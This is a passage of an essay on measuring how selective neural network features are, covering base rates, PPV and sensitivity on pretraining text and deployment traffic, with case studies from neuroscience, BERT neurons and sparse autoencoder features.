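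That raises the question of which stage of training counts. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) describe fine-tuning, the second main phase for commercial models, which follows pretraining. People or other AI systems rate the model's responses, and training makes highly rated kinds of response more likely. A feature that first helped to predict newspaper text might later help the model refuse to assist with fraud. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) argues that functions can change, as Play-Doh's did when it went from wallpaper cleaner to toy.

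Training gradients help identify which inputs are relevant to a claim about a neuron. If the simplest kind of neuron outputs zero on every text in a training stage, its own weights get no gradient, so that stage selects neither for nor against its response. Changes in earlier layers can still alter what makes it fire. A researcher with the fine-tuning data can therefore check whether a neuron fired on any of it before counting fine-tuning as part of the neuron's history. An SAE feature needs more care because a second network defined it after the model was trained. Selection can explain the feature only if its direction matches something the model uses.

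### What the component contributes in use

In 1975 the philosopher Robert Cummins proposed a theory in which a part's function doesn't depend on its history. The function is the part's contribution to some capacity of the system that contains it. The heart of Swampman, an imagined creature formed by chance, has the function of pumping because it pumps blood around his body. If the capacity of interest is what a model does for its current users, and a component contributes to that capacity only on inputs the model receives in deployment, then the component's function depends on its behaviour on those inputs. The training data would then matter only as far as they resemble deployment inputs.

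This argument is about what the model uses, not what a firing indicates. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, distinguish four properties of an internal state: it may carry information, the information may be useful for the system's goals, it may be in a usable format, and the system may actually use it. For example, the texture of a maze's walls is of little use to a rat searching for food, but could become useful if the rat had to climb out. The tax feature could track tax evasion perfectly in the assistant's traffic without affecting any answer. It would then have no function in Cummins's sense, but would still be good for detecting tax evasion.

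Cummins's account is often criticised for allowing too many functions. If someone treats a doctor and a patient as one system, the noise of the patient's heart has a function, because it contributes to the doctor's ability to diagnose heart disease. Applying the account to a network therefore requires first choosing a system and a capacity. If one company builds a finance assistant and another builds a tool for writing games on the same model with the same weights, the tax feature can have a different function in each. A defender of the account can accept that result, but then the theory doesn't determine an input distribution until someone has chosen a product. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* describes a position by Nanda and colleagues that makes such a choice explicit, in which researchers start from an ultimate goal and choose test tasks on which success would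 bring that goal closer.

Cummins's account also makes it hard to say that a component has malfunctioned. If the tax feature fires on recipes by fluke, nothing in the definition makes its contribution there a mistake.

Nicholas Shea takes an intermediate position. According to *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), he holds that three kinds of process can stabilise a behaviour and so determine what counts as success: natural selection, contribution to the persistence of an individual organism or system, and learning from feedback. Landau and Keren add that, for Shea, Swampman has no settled representations at first but acquires them by interacting with the world and learning from the results.

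If a component gets its functions from its history, every stage of a language model's training is relevant. Deployment traffic is also relevant if the developer trains the model further on users' ratings, because the rated conversations become part of that history. If the weights stay fixed and nobody acts on the results, more messages add nothing. It is less clear whether deployment traffic counts when a company keeps one version of a model in service and withdraws another because users prefer the first. That looks more like persistence than learning, and it selects whole models, so we may learn little from it about any single feature.

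None of these theories makes one distribution right for every claim. The argument from selected function gives a fairly convincing reason to use the training data for a claim about what training did, but no reason to use it for a claim about what a component's firing will indicate in a product. That second claim is about frequencies in the product's traffic, which an operator can measure without a theory of function.

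### Misfires and labels that are too narrow

Theories of function matter more when a component fires on something odd. Landau and Keren give the philosopher Jerry Fodor's example of a mental state that normally occurs when a person sees a dog, but also when the person sees a horse in poor light. The state might represent a dog, in which case the person has mistaken the horse for one, or it might represent "dog, or horse in poor light", in which case there was no mistake. A list of the state's causes can't settle the question, because it includes the horse either way. Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

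Researchers run into this problem when they revise labels. Suppose a feature labelled "tax evasion" also fires on guides to a computer game in which players hide gold from a tax collector. Researchers could keep the label and count the guides as false positives, or change it to "tax evasion, or hiding gold in games". Scores will tend to favour the longer label. But a label that listed every kind of input on which the feature fires, and no others, would have perfect sensitivity and PPV while explaining nothing. Templeton and colleagues faced a milder case when their apparent typo feature fired on division by zero. They widened the label to errors in code instead of recording a misfire. This was sensible because the short phrase covered both cases and, unlike a list, allowed predictions about new ones.

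Teleosemantics offers a principled answer, which is that a state with the function of representing one thing is in error when it activates for another. On Millikan's account, a state's function depends on what it did under normal conditions, meaning those in which selection favoured it. For the game guides, a researcher would ask whether firing on them improved the model's predictions during training. Ablation is one way to investigate this. If the firings helped, perhaps because similar words follow when people hide gold and when they hide income, the label should include the guides. If the firings made the predictions worse, they are errors that training did not remove, like the false firings in the earlier calculation. If the training text contained no such guides, firing on them neither helped nor hurt, and the answer depends on how broadly one describes the response that training selected.

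But "normal" here means normal in training. In the finance assistant's normal use, game guides rarely appear and a firing on one wastes a reviewer's time, so the operator calls the firing a false alarm. The researcher who studies pretraining calls it correct. Although they agree about every activation, they label the firing differently because each has already chosen a population of inputs. It would be circular to justify that choice by saying that the firing is an error.

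### A brain area "selective for pain"

A public dispute among neuroscientists in 2015 and 2016 was largely about this kind of choice. The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex (dACC), a brain region, becomes active in studies of pain, self-control, conflicting responses and attention-grabbing stimuli. In *The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is selective for pain*, Lieberman and Eisenberger (2015) asked which of these an active dACC indicates.

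They used Neurosynth, an automated database that links the locations of brain activity in 10,903 studies to words that appear often in the articles. They compared how strongly activity at eight points along the dACC was associated with the terms "pain", "executive", "conflict" and "salience". The association was significant for "pain" at seven points, for "conflict" at one, and for "executive" and "salience" at none. They concluded that the dACC is selective for pain.

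Neurosynth calculated the probability of each term, given activity at a point, with a prior fixed at 0.5. For "pain", this assumes that half of all studies had the term, when only 410 of them, just under 4%, did. Boeken, Cieslik and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing functional modules in the human thalamus*, set out the calculation, which is Bayes' rule with a chosen prior instead of the measured prevalence. At 0.5 the prior odds are even, so the result depends only on the likelihood ratio. A result of 0.82, for example, means that activity is about 4.6 times as likely in studies with the term as in studies without it. With the actual share of pain studies as the prior, the same likelihood ratio gives a probability of about 15%. Lieberman and Eisenberger warned that 0.82 would not mean an 82% chance, and they based their tests on z-scores instead.

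Yarkoni (2015), the creator of Neurosynth, objected to this use of z-scores in *Still not selective*. A z-score measures the strength of the evidence that an association exists, not the probability of pain, and it stays the same whatever the prior. On Yarkoni's brain maps, the probability of pain ranges from about 70% to 90% with the fixed prior. With pain's frequency in the database as the prior, it peaks at around 20%, in a different area, and is at most 10% in most of the dACC. The term "motor", which occurs in about 18% of studies, was a better guess than "pain" throughout the dACC, even though "pain" had the higher z-scores in most of it.

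Yarkoni and colleagues had fixed the prior on purpose, to make terms easier to compare. The term "memory" occurs in about 16% of the studies, and if the prior matched how often each term really occurs in them, common terms like this would rank above rare ones almost regardless of the brain activity. Yarkoni did not think either prior was realistic, since pain could be ten times as common in people's lives as it is in imaging studies.

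In *Pain in the ACC?*, Wager, Atlas and colleagues sorted studies by hand instead of relying on automatic word counts. They took one of the seven points that had come out as selective for pain, found 647 studies that reported activity within 8 millimetres of it, and sorted the first 240 by topic from their titles and abstracts. Pain was the topic of 12%, which they describe as on a par with language, emotion, attention and memory. Grouped more broadly, 50% of the studies were about cognition, 20% about social and emotional processes, and 19% about pain, touch or other bodily matters. Sorting by hand removes errors due to ambiguous words such as "salience", but the percentages still depend on which experiments neuroscientists chose to run. If they had run twice as many pain studies with the same pattern of results, the 12% would have been about 21%.

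Lieberman's group stood by its conclusion in *Reply to Wager et al* (Torre, Lieberman and colleagues, 2016), arguing that a flaw in the reanalysis made the area's contribution to pain look too small. The group also presented new probabilities, using what the reply's title calls "fair priors", and these were again higher for pain than for executive control, conflict and salience.

The right prior depends on the claim. Equal priors suit the claim that dACC activity is stronger evidence for pain than for the alternatives, because they remove the effect of how often neuroscientists study each topic. But for someone who sees dACC activity in a new study and wants to know whether the participants were in pain, Wager and colleagues' 12% is a better starting point, if the new study resembles those in the database. The two sides also disagreed about the word "selective". In a reply that Yarkoni quotes,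 Lieberman and Eisenberger distinguished a strong sense, in which only pain activates the area, from a weak one, in which pain activates it more reliably than executive control, conflict or salience do. They said they had meant the weak sense, so their claim depends on a comparison with those few alternatives.

Even when a brain area has long been linked with one function, the probability that a task involves that function when the area is active can be modest. Poldrack used another database, BrainMap, to estimate this probability for language and Broca's area and got 0.69, according to Pessoa (2014) in *Understanding brain networks and brain organization*.

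### What carries over to networks

A balanced test set has the same effect as Neurosynth's fixed prior. The resulting PPV is useful for comparing labels, but it can't be taken as the share of firings that will be correct on other input distributions. A database's contents can also mislead, because a collection of labelled passages contains whatever its makers found interesting or easy to label, just as the imaging literature contains what neuroscientists chose to study. When a language model judges whether passages mention tax evasion, its judgement is a proxy for the concept, as the words of an article were a proxy for a mental process.

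Usable priors are much less scarce for networks than for brains. Yarkoni concluded that reverse inference is almost impossible in individual imaging studies, because nobody knows how likely a given mental process was to begin with. A researcher studying a language model can draw a million passages from a named corpus and estimate how often the concept occurs. The researcher can also read a single component's exact activation on each passage, whereas an imaging study measures the combined activity of many neurons (the dACC has about 550 million). If two reference classes give different answers, the researcher can often sample their overlap, as Reichenbach advised. Researchers therefore have little excuse for reporting only a result at a prevalence of 50%.

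Outsiders usually can't sample deployment traffic. Even a large sample contains few examples of a rare concept, and someone has to recognise them. An operator choosing an alarm also cares about messages that users haven't written yet, and even a perfect record of past traffic is only a substitute for those.

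## Measuring selectivity on pretraining text

Pretraining text is the broadest of the four kinds of input. It touches on nearly everything people write about, so a component has many chances to fire on something its label leaves out. It is also the relevant population for claims about what training selected a component to do.

The exact text is often unavailable, though, because many developers don't disclose what they trained on. *FaithfulSAE* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) gives Meta's Llama models as an example. Researchers then substitute a public corpus, as Paulo and colleagues did when they ran RedPajama-v2 through Gemma 2 9B. Passage length is also part of the reference distribution. The 15% of features that seemed dead in that experiment had been tested on 256-token passages. On 1,024-token passages, the length used to train the SAE, only 5% of features never fired. A mismatch also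 seems to matter more for larger SAEs. About 30% of the features in the 131,000-feature SAE fired at most 200 times in 10 million tokens, compared with about 10% in a 16,000-feature SAE. The team inferred that the larger SAE had learned more features specific to its training data.

Fine-tuning adds another complication. Anthropic had already fine-tuned Claude 3 Sonnet for conversation when Templeton and colleagues studied it. The text they used for the SAE resembled parts of the pretraining data, and included no images and no conversations in the model's usual format. Some features still fired on images and on such conversations, but rates measured on the SAE's text don't carry over to either. Those rates also don't describe the model during pretraining, because fine-tuning changed its weights. To study what pretraining selected, a researcher would ideally run the pretraining text through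 the model as it was before fine-tuning.

### A neuron with three meanings

The best-known warning about the choice of corpus is older than the use of SAEs on language models. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied a Google model from 2018 that people mostly used for turning sentences into vectors. They ran 624,712 sentences from four corpora through BERT and recorded 768 numbers for each sentence, the activations of the neurons in the final layer at the marker that opens the sentence. For a sample of neurons, they then read the ten sentences in a corpus with the highest activations. Neuron 221 seemed to have a clear meaning in each of the three corpora for which they quote sentences:

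| Corpus | Sentences | What most activated neuron 221 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | 164,246 | Questions about what a song means |
| Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset | 58,645 | Historical events, with the date first |
| Online novels | 198,085 | A character taking out an object |
| Random Wikipedia text | 203,736 | None quoted |

To find out how common this was, annotators read sets of ten sentences and noted any pattern. They knew which corpus a set came from, but not whether it contained a neuron's top sentences or random ones. Some sets contained the top sentences for a random direction, an arbitrary weighted combination of all 768 neurons.

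| Sets of ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 20 (80%) | 2 (8%) |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) | 6 (18%) |
| Random sentences | 29 | 4 (14%) | 11 (38%) |

The paper refers to 25 neurons, but its counts for the four corpora add up to 25, so each of the 25 seems to be one neuron's sentences from one corpus. A neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average across the four corpora. Someone using only one corpus would have found a label for most neurons, and would often have found a different one using another corpus. Random directions produced patterns just as often, so a pattern is not evidence that the network uses the neuron as a unit.

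Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion largely to the geometry of the vectors. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, and each corpus occupies its own region of the space, distinct enough that a linear classifier could tell with high accuracy which corpus a sentence came from. The Quora questions farthest along any direction lie at one edge of the Quora region, where many are neighbours and so tend to share a topic. The sentences from novels that lie farthest along the same direction are at the edge of a different region and tend to share a different topic. The direction need not encode either topic. The annotators' readiness to see patterns also played a part, as one found 0.56 patterns per set and another found 1.6.

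The 1% of Quora questions most distant from the rest filled 48% of top-ten places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. But removing the most distant 10% of questions did not eliminate the illusion.

Some neurons do have a meaning that holds across corpora, but reading ten top sentences is a poor way to find it. The team sorted each corpus by a neuron's activation, divided it into fifths, and checked whether a common word became steadily more or less frequent from one fifth to the next. In a single corpus, this happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs. For about 1.6% of pairs, the word's frequency rose in all four corpora or fell in all four, which would happen by chance for about one pair in 100 million.

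Google pretrained BERT on Wikipedia and books, so at least two of the four corpora were close to samples of its training text. A researcher who uses pretraining text but reads only one part of it can therefore still be misled. Pooling the parts and reading the top ten sentences overall doesn't help much either, because all ten may come from whichever part contains the most extreme sentences. It is safer to report rates for each part of the corpus (web pages, books, code and so on) as well as for the whole.

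### What changed with next-token neurons and features

A later paper, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), attributes the result to subtle polysemanticity, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated things. Each corpus might then contain only some of those things. If so, components that respond to only one thing should be less prone to the illusion.

In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) make this argument for next-token neurons. The output weights of such a neuron closely match the vector for one token, so the model is more likely to produce that token when the neuron is active. They expected these neurons to behave more consistently across contexts than the ones in BERT. They also took their 10,000 prompts from the Pile, which combines many smaller datasets. In each of the 50 cases they tabulated, the prompts that most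 activated the neuron came from at least two of those datasets, and most often from four.

This is a reasonable argument, but Neo and colleagues say only that their approach "may avoid" the illusion. They did not label the neurons separately on each dataset and compare the labels, and they studied only the strongest activations. The consistency is also mainly in the neuron's output. Their neuron for the token "number" is active when that word is about to come, both in "debuted at number one" and in "passport number", but different attention heads activate it in the two cases. "Predicts 'number'" describes the neuron's effect well, but not the kind of text it responds to.

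Researchers studying SAE features also changed how they sampled examples. Earlier work at Anthropic had relied mainly on top examples. Bricken and colleagues considered this a weakness because many neurons seem to have one meaning at their highest activations but have several at lower ones. They therefore divided the range between zero and the maximum activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled from all of them. One of them rated 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons on a scale up to 14, without knowing which were features and which were neurons. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the rater could not form a hypothesis. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two raters likewise looked at both the top 20 examples and random examples from lower ranges.

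Bricken and colleagues also ran a control similar to BERT's random directions. They shuffled the weights of their trained model, which destroyed what it had learned, and trained an SAE on the result. Human raters scored features from the real model higher, but in the automated test, where a language model predicts activations from a label, the median score was higher for the shuffled model. Many of the shuffled model's features fired on a single token, which is easy to describe and predict. A high label score on broad text can therefore come from patterns in the text alone, and a shuffled model's score is a baseline for what to expect without any learning.

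### Testing a feature on every token

Reading examples, even from the whole range, does not give a rate for the corpus. To get one, Bricken and colleagues chose concepts that a program can recognise, such as text in Arabic script, and checked tens of millions of tokens automatically. Their stand-in for the concept is a score for a string of text $s$:

$$\log \frac{P(s \mid \text{Arabic})}{P(s)} = \log \frac{P(\text{Arabic} \mid s)}{P(\text{Arabic})}$$

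The two sides are equal by Bayes' rule, and the right-hand side is easy to compute. Unicode, the standard numbering of characters, assigns Arabic script its own blocks of numbers. The team set $P(\text{Arabic} \mid s)$ to 1 if all the characters in the string came from these blocks and to $10^{-10}$ otherwise. Some tokens contain only part of a character. For these, the team sampled occurrences and counted how many were in Arabic script. They gave each token the highest score of any string ending with it, because the feature may also be reacting to earlier tokens.

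Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the feature fired. That 81% is the feature's positive predictive value (PPV) on the training text. The PPV was 25% where the feature was barely active and 98% where its activation was above 5.

These percentages understate how informative the feature is. The odds that a token is Arabic are about 1 to 768 before we know whether the feature fired. A PPV of 81% is odds of about 4.3 to 1, so a firing multiplies the odds by roughly 3,300. Even the weakest firings multiply them by about 260, and firings above 5 multiply them by about 38,000. In a corpus where Arabic was ten times rarer, the PPV would be 30% if the feature's sensitivity and false-positive rate stayed the same.

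The feature misses some Arabic, including several examples of the prefix "al-" (the definite article), where another Arabic feature fired instead. The correlation between the feature's activation and the stand-in was 0.74 across 40 million tokens. This correlation depends on both kinds of error and on how common Arabic is.

A faulty stand-in can make a selective feature look unselective. The stand-in for DNA sequences accepts only unbroken strings of the letters A, C, G and T, so it rejects "TGG AGT" because of the space. The team looked at examples where the DNA feature and its stand-in disagreed, and in all but two the feature was indicating a real DNA sequence. Another feature, which fires on base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, had a correlation of only 0.38 with its stand-in. The team attributed this mostly to the stand-in, which also accepts hexadecimal numbers. It is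 therefore worth reading a sample of the disagreements before concluding that a feature is unselective.

The bigger limitation is that few concepts can be identified by their alphabet. Bricken and colleagues picked these features because they were easy to analyse, and said it would be difficult to write a similar program for text about fantasy games, for example.

### Grading by activation level

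A language model can judge concepts like that. Templeton and colleagues used Claude 3 Opus this way for four features, which they chose for their straightforward labels. Claude's ratings fell as the activations weakened. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, fired weakly on other San Francisco landmarks and on similar bridges. A feature for transport infrastructure, such as tunnels and railway lines, fired weakly on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for which parts.

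The team suggests several possible reasons. A weak activation may represent low confidence or a loosely related idea. The SAE may have separated the features imperfectly, or the label may be slightly wrong in a way that shows up only at low activations. The team is not very worried about the weakest activations, because the strongest ones have the most effect on the model's behaviour. That is a good reason if the claim is about behaviour, but an alarm that goes off at any activation above zero will also go off for weak ones, which may far outnumber the strong ones.

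The ratings at each activation level are also not yet a PPV. That requires knowing how many of the firings occur at each level.

### Sampling by activation band

The following procedure gives a PPV for any concept that a reader can recognise, even a rare one.

1. Run a large random sample of the corpus through the model and record the component's highest activation on each passage.
2. Divide the passages into bands by activation, with a separate band for those on which the component is silent, and count the passages in each band.
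3. Draw passages at random from each band and decide whether each contains the concept, without looking at the activation.
4. Multiply the share of passages with the concept in each band by the number of passages in that band.

If band $b$ contains $N_b$ passages and a share $h_b$ of those read contain the concept, then

$$\text{PPV} \approx \frac{\sum_b N_b h_b}{\sum_b N_b}$$

where the sums cover only the bands in which the component fires.

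Suppose a researcher runs ten million web passages through the model with the invented tax evasion feature from earlier. The feature fires on 10,900 passages, and the researcher reads 400 of them.

| Band | Passages | Read | Mention tax evasion | Estimated mentions in band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 1,100 | 100 | 55 | 605 |
| Medium | 1,800 | 100 | 10 | 180 |
| Weak | 8,000 | 200 | 3 | 120 |
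| All firings | 10,900 | 400 | 68 | 905 |

The estimated PPV is 905 / 10,900, or 8.3%, with a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 10%. Dividing 68 by 400 without applying the weights would give 17%, about twice the weighted estimate, because the researcher deliberately read a large share of the strong band. Reading 400 firings chosen at random would also be valid, but the standard error would be about 1.4 percentage points instead of 0.9. The researcher can also use the bands to estimate the PPV at higher thresholds, which is 27% for the strong and medium bands together and 55% for the strong band alone.

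Suppose the researcher had instead read only the 20 strongest activations and found that all of them mentioned tax evasion. This shows that at least 20 of the 10,900 firings are correct. The other 10,880 could all be correct or all be wrong, so the PPV could be anything from 0.2% to 100%. If the researcher read the entire strong band, they would find 605 correct firings but leave 9,800 passages unread, so the PPV could still be anything from 6% to 95%. The top activations are not a random sample of the firings, so the share of correct ones among them gives the PPV only for a very high threshold.

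### When the sample contains no examples

Sensitivity is harder to measure than PPV because it depends on the mentions the feature missed, which are among the nearly ten million passages where it did not activate. Suppose the researcher reads 1,000 randomly chosen passages from this group and finds no mention of tax evasion. If a share $r$ of the group mentioned it, the probability of finding none in $n$ random draws would be $(1-r)^n$. This probability falls to 5% when $r$ is about $3/n$, so with 95% confidence $r is at most about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

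Here the limit is 3 in 1,000, which allows for about 30,000 missed mentions. The feature caught about 905, so its sensitivity could be as low as 3%. To show that it is at least 50%, the researcher would have to read about 33,000 silent passages and find no mentions.

The same rule applies to features that seem dead. Bricken and colleagues found that 168 of the 4,096 features in their main SAE never fired on a sample of 100 million tokens. Such a feature probably fires on fewer than 3 in 100 million tokens of that corpus, but it could still fire dozens of times in a few billion tokens. The rule assumes independent draws, so a thousand passages copied from a few websites provide much weaker evidence than a thousand from different ones.

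A quick guess about where the concept occurs can reduce the number of passages that must be read. To test labels in vision models, Oikarinen and colleagues used a model that matches images with text to guess which images contained the concept, then sampled more heavily where both the guess and the neuron's activation were high. Without such a guess, sampling by activation alone was still much better than uniform sampling. For text, a keyword search could serve the same purpose. Suppose that 50,000 of the silent passages contain words such as "undeclared" or "offshore", and that 2 of 1,000 read from this group mention tax evasion. This sample suggests about 100 missed mentions and a sensitivity of 90%, though with only two examples the sensitivity could easily be 75%. The estimate assumes that hardly any passages without the keywords mention tax evasion, and the rule of three still applies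 to those passages.

Oikarinen and colleagues used Bayes' rule to combine several people's ratings of an image, to reduce the effect of raters' mistakes. They used their measured error rate of 13% and a prior of 1% that the concept was present. With those figures, one "yes" raises the probability to only 6%, and three out of three raise it to 75%. In the tax example, only about 1 in 100,000 silent passages contains the concept, so even three "yes" ratings out of three would raise the probability to just 0.3%. Each apparent miss therefore needs a careful check instead of a vote.

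Weighting by frequency can make a single overall score uninformative. Bricken and colleagues tried it when scoring labels, giving full weight to random tokens and weighting the tokens from each activation interval by how often the feature fired in that interval. Because the features typically fired on between one in a thousand and one in a million tokens, nearly all the weight fell on tokens where they were silent. A label could score well by predicting silence almost everywhere, while even a small false-positive rate lowered the score heavily. The weights were correct, but the score combined accuracy on tokens where the feature fired with accuracy on tokens where it was silent. Reporting PPV and sensitivity separately avoids this.

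### The autoencoder's training data

All these measurements take the feature as given, but the feature itself depends on the text used to train the SAE. For several kinds of concept, including cities and foods, Templeton and colleagues found that an SAE became more likely than not to have a feature for a concept once its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. By this estimate, an SAE would need about a billion live features to have one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. A corpus with more tax law in it would therefore probably yield more, and narrower, features about tax. (SAEs trained on chat raise further questions, which belong with deployment traffic.)

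Cho and colleagues tested whether SAEs are better when trained on text written by the model under study. They gave each model only the token that marks the start of a text, had it generate about 100 million tokens in most cases, and trained SAEs on that text. This avoids the need for undisclosed training data, since the model's output reflects what it learned. However, the generated text is less varied than the training data. For Gemma 2B, the first tokens of the generated texts covered only 0.4% of the vocabulary.

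Their main measure was stability. They trained two SAEs that differed only in their random starting values, paired the features one to one, and counted a pair as shared if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For Pythia 2.8B, an open model trained on the Pile, 29% of features were shared when the SAEs were trained on the model's own text, compared with 13% to 22% when they were trained on three collections of instructions and answers. For the smaller Pythia 1.4B, the figure was 71% for the model's own text and for two of the collections, and 61% for the third.

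Ordinary web text did at least as well. In five other models, SAEs trained on the Pile shared more features across random seeds than those trained on the model's own text, and SAEs trained on FineWeb, another web corpus, did so in four of the five. Cho and colleagues think web corpora are diverse enough to cover what these models learned. The differences between corpora were small compared with the differences between models. In Llama 3.1 8B, only 9% to 11% of features had a close match after a change of random seed with every corpus.

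The model's own text also did better on two other measures. In five of seven models, it produced a smaller share of "fake features", defined as those that fire on more than 10% of randomly generated token sequences, than web text did. The two exceptions were the Pythia models, whose pretraining corpus was one of the web corpora in the comparison. Simple classifiers also performed better on the SAE's output with the model's own text in 12 of 18 comparisons. The team did not check whether individual features were easier to interpret, so it is unclear whether labels would improve.

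*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared SAEs trained on between 5 million and 500 million tokens from three language models. With more data, reconstruction quality often levelled off early, while the share of reproducible features kept rising. Random sampling generally gave better reconstructions, whereas deliberately choosing diverse text often gave better scores for automatic labels. Diverse selection makes rare kinds of text more common than they are in the corpus, so the firing rate and PPV of a feature trained this way still need to be measured on a random sample.

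## Measuring selectivity on the traffic a deployed model receives

When someone will act on a component's activation, the relevant inputs are the ones the deployed product receives. Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, offers a similar case, although it uses a separate small model and not a component of the chat model. This classifier scans conversations for suicide and self-harm, and when it flags one, the site shows a banner with sources of help. The people who maintain such a classifier need to know its positive predictive value (PPV), the fraction of its flags that are correct, on that product's conversations.

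The planned action also determines what counts as a true alarm. Anthropic's classifier flags fictional scenarios about suicide as well as possible suicidal thoughts. A novelist can easily ignore a banner, so it may be reasonable to count a scene from a novel as a true alarm. If the alarm led someone to call emergency services, the same scene would have to count as a false alarm.

### What a conversation contains besides the user's words

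A deployed model receives much more than the user types. A chat template adds markers at the start and end of each turn, and a feature that fires on a marker will fire in every conversation. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) told the language model that wrote their labels to ignore activations on the end-of-turn marker.

Operators also put instructions, called a system prompt, before each conversation. If the finance assistant's system prompt includes an instruction not to help anyone evade taxes, the hypothetical tax evasion feature may fire in every conversation before the user's first message. Excluding the system prompt from the count removes those firings, but attention heads can still carry information from it to later tokens.

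System prompts also change what the model writes. Jiang and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 2,000 programming problems, with and without a one-line system prompt saying that it was being evaluated. The share of replies with structured thinking was 19 percentage points higher with that line. Any component that responds to this style would fire more often, even though the users' requests were identical.

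The model's replies can also repeat a concept. If a user asks about tax evasion and the model answers that it can't help with tax evasion, the feature may fire twice for one request. Tool output, such as a web page the model fetches, may mention the concept when the user never did. An operator can record firings separately for the system prompt, the user, the model and its tools, then decide which of these sources should raise an alarm.

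Longer inputs are more likely to contain a false firing, even if the kind of text stays the same. Suppose a feature fires wrongly on one token in a million, independently of the other tokens. The probability of at least one false firing is 0.05% in a 500-token message and about 59% in a 900,000-token prompt. In practice, false firings tend to cluster, which lowers the second figure, but a threshold set on short messages can still be far too lenient for long ones.

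### Published figures for sensitive topics

Developers have published several estimates of how common certain kinds of conversation are in real use. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) covers three mental health topics. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) counts Claude.ai conversations in which people ask what they should do in their own lives. An earlier Anthropic report counted "affective" conversations, defined as personal exchanges motivated by emotional or psychological needs, such as coaching or companionship. ForkLog's *The Overstated Popularity of AI Emotional Support* gives the resulting figure.

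*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation distorts a user's beliefs, values or actions. Anthropic reports the rate for severe distortion of beliefs about reality, and the news site The Decoder gives the rates for values and actions.

| Topic | Product | Share | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
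| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | ChatGPT | 0.07% | Users active in a week |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | ChatGPT | 0.01% | Messages |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | ChatGPT | 0.15% | Users active in a week |
| Explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent | ChatGPT | 0.05% | Messages |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 0.15% | Users active in a week |
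| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 0.03% | Messages |
| Personal guidance | Claude.ai | 6% | Conversations |
| Affective conversations | Claude.ai | 2.9% | Conversations |
| Severe potential to distort beliefs about reality | Claude.ai | 1 in 1,300 | Conversations |
| Severe potential to distort value judgements | Claude.ai | 1 in 2,100 | Conversations |
| Severe potential to distort actions | Claude.ai | 1 in 6,000 | Conversations |

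Small changes in definition change these numbers a lot. Milder disempowerment potential occurred in one in 50 to one in 70 conversations, so an alarm for mild cases would have many times more cases to catch than one for severe cases. The studies that reported 2.9% and 6% counted different things, so the difference does not show that people brought twice as many personal matters to Claude in 2026. The 6% also comes from a sample that Anthropic had filtered for unique users, reducing a million conversations to about 639,000, so heavy users count for less in it than in the actual traffic.

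Errors in detection matter most for the rarest topics. If a classifier flags a share $q$ of messages, solving the earlier formula for the firing rate gives the prevalence:

$$p = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

Suppose a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.9 flags 0.05% of messages. The prevalence is 0.044% if the classifier's false-positive rate is 0.01%, but only 0.022% if that rate is 0.03%. Few test sets are large enough to distinguish those two false-positive rates. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its estimates significantly.

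### Alarms per million messages

OpenAI's figure of 0.05% for messages with signs of suicidal thoughts or intent means 500 such messages per million. A feature with the tax feature's sensitivity of 0.9 and false-positive rate of 0.001 would fire on 450 of them and on about 1,000 of the other 999,500. Its PPV would be 450 out of 1,450, or 31%.

| Assumed false-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | PPV |
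|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 450 | 9,995 | 4% |
| 0.001 | 450 | 1,000 | 31% |
| 0.0001 | 450 | 100 | 82% |

To reach a PPV of 90%, the feature could fire wrongly on at most one message in 20,000. Signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.01% of messages. At that rate, the original assumptions give 90 true alarms and 1,000 false ones, a PPV of 8%.

An operator who wants to contact users needs to calculate the PPV per user rather than per message. Suppose each of a million ChatGPT users sends 30 messages in a week. By OpenAI's estimate, 700 of them show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the false-positive rate is 0.001 per message and errors are independent, each of the other users has a 3% chance of at least one false alarm, so about 29,500 of them are wrongly flagged. Even if the feature catches all 700, only 2.3% of the flagged users show such signs, compared with 8% of the flagged messages.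 The PPV is lower for users because the true alarms are concentrated on a few people, with about four relevant messages each, while the false ones are spread over many. If false alarms also cluster, for instance on novelists, the difference between the two PPVs is smaller.

Doing the same with OpenAI's two suicide figures would be a mistake, because the user figure includes only explicit signs, while the message figure also includes implicit ones.

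Some concepts can only be recognized from more than one message. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes requests that look ordinary unless they are read with earlier signs of distress, sometimes from a separate conversation. If a distress feature fires on such a request, an annotator who sees only the last message would count it as a false positive. OpenAI addresses the missing context by giving the model short notes on earlier safety-relevant context. These notes become part of the model's input, so a distress feature might fire on a note when the new message contains no distress.

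### Do the error rates carry over?

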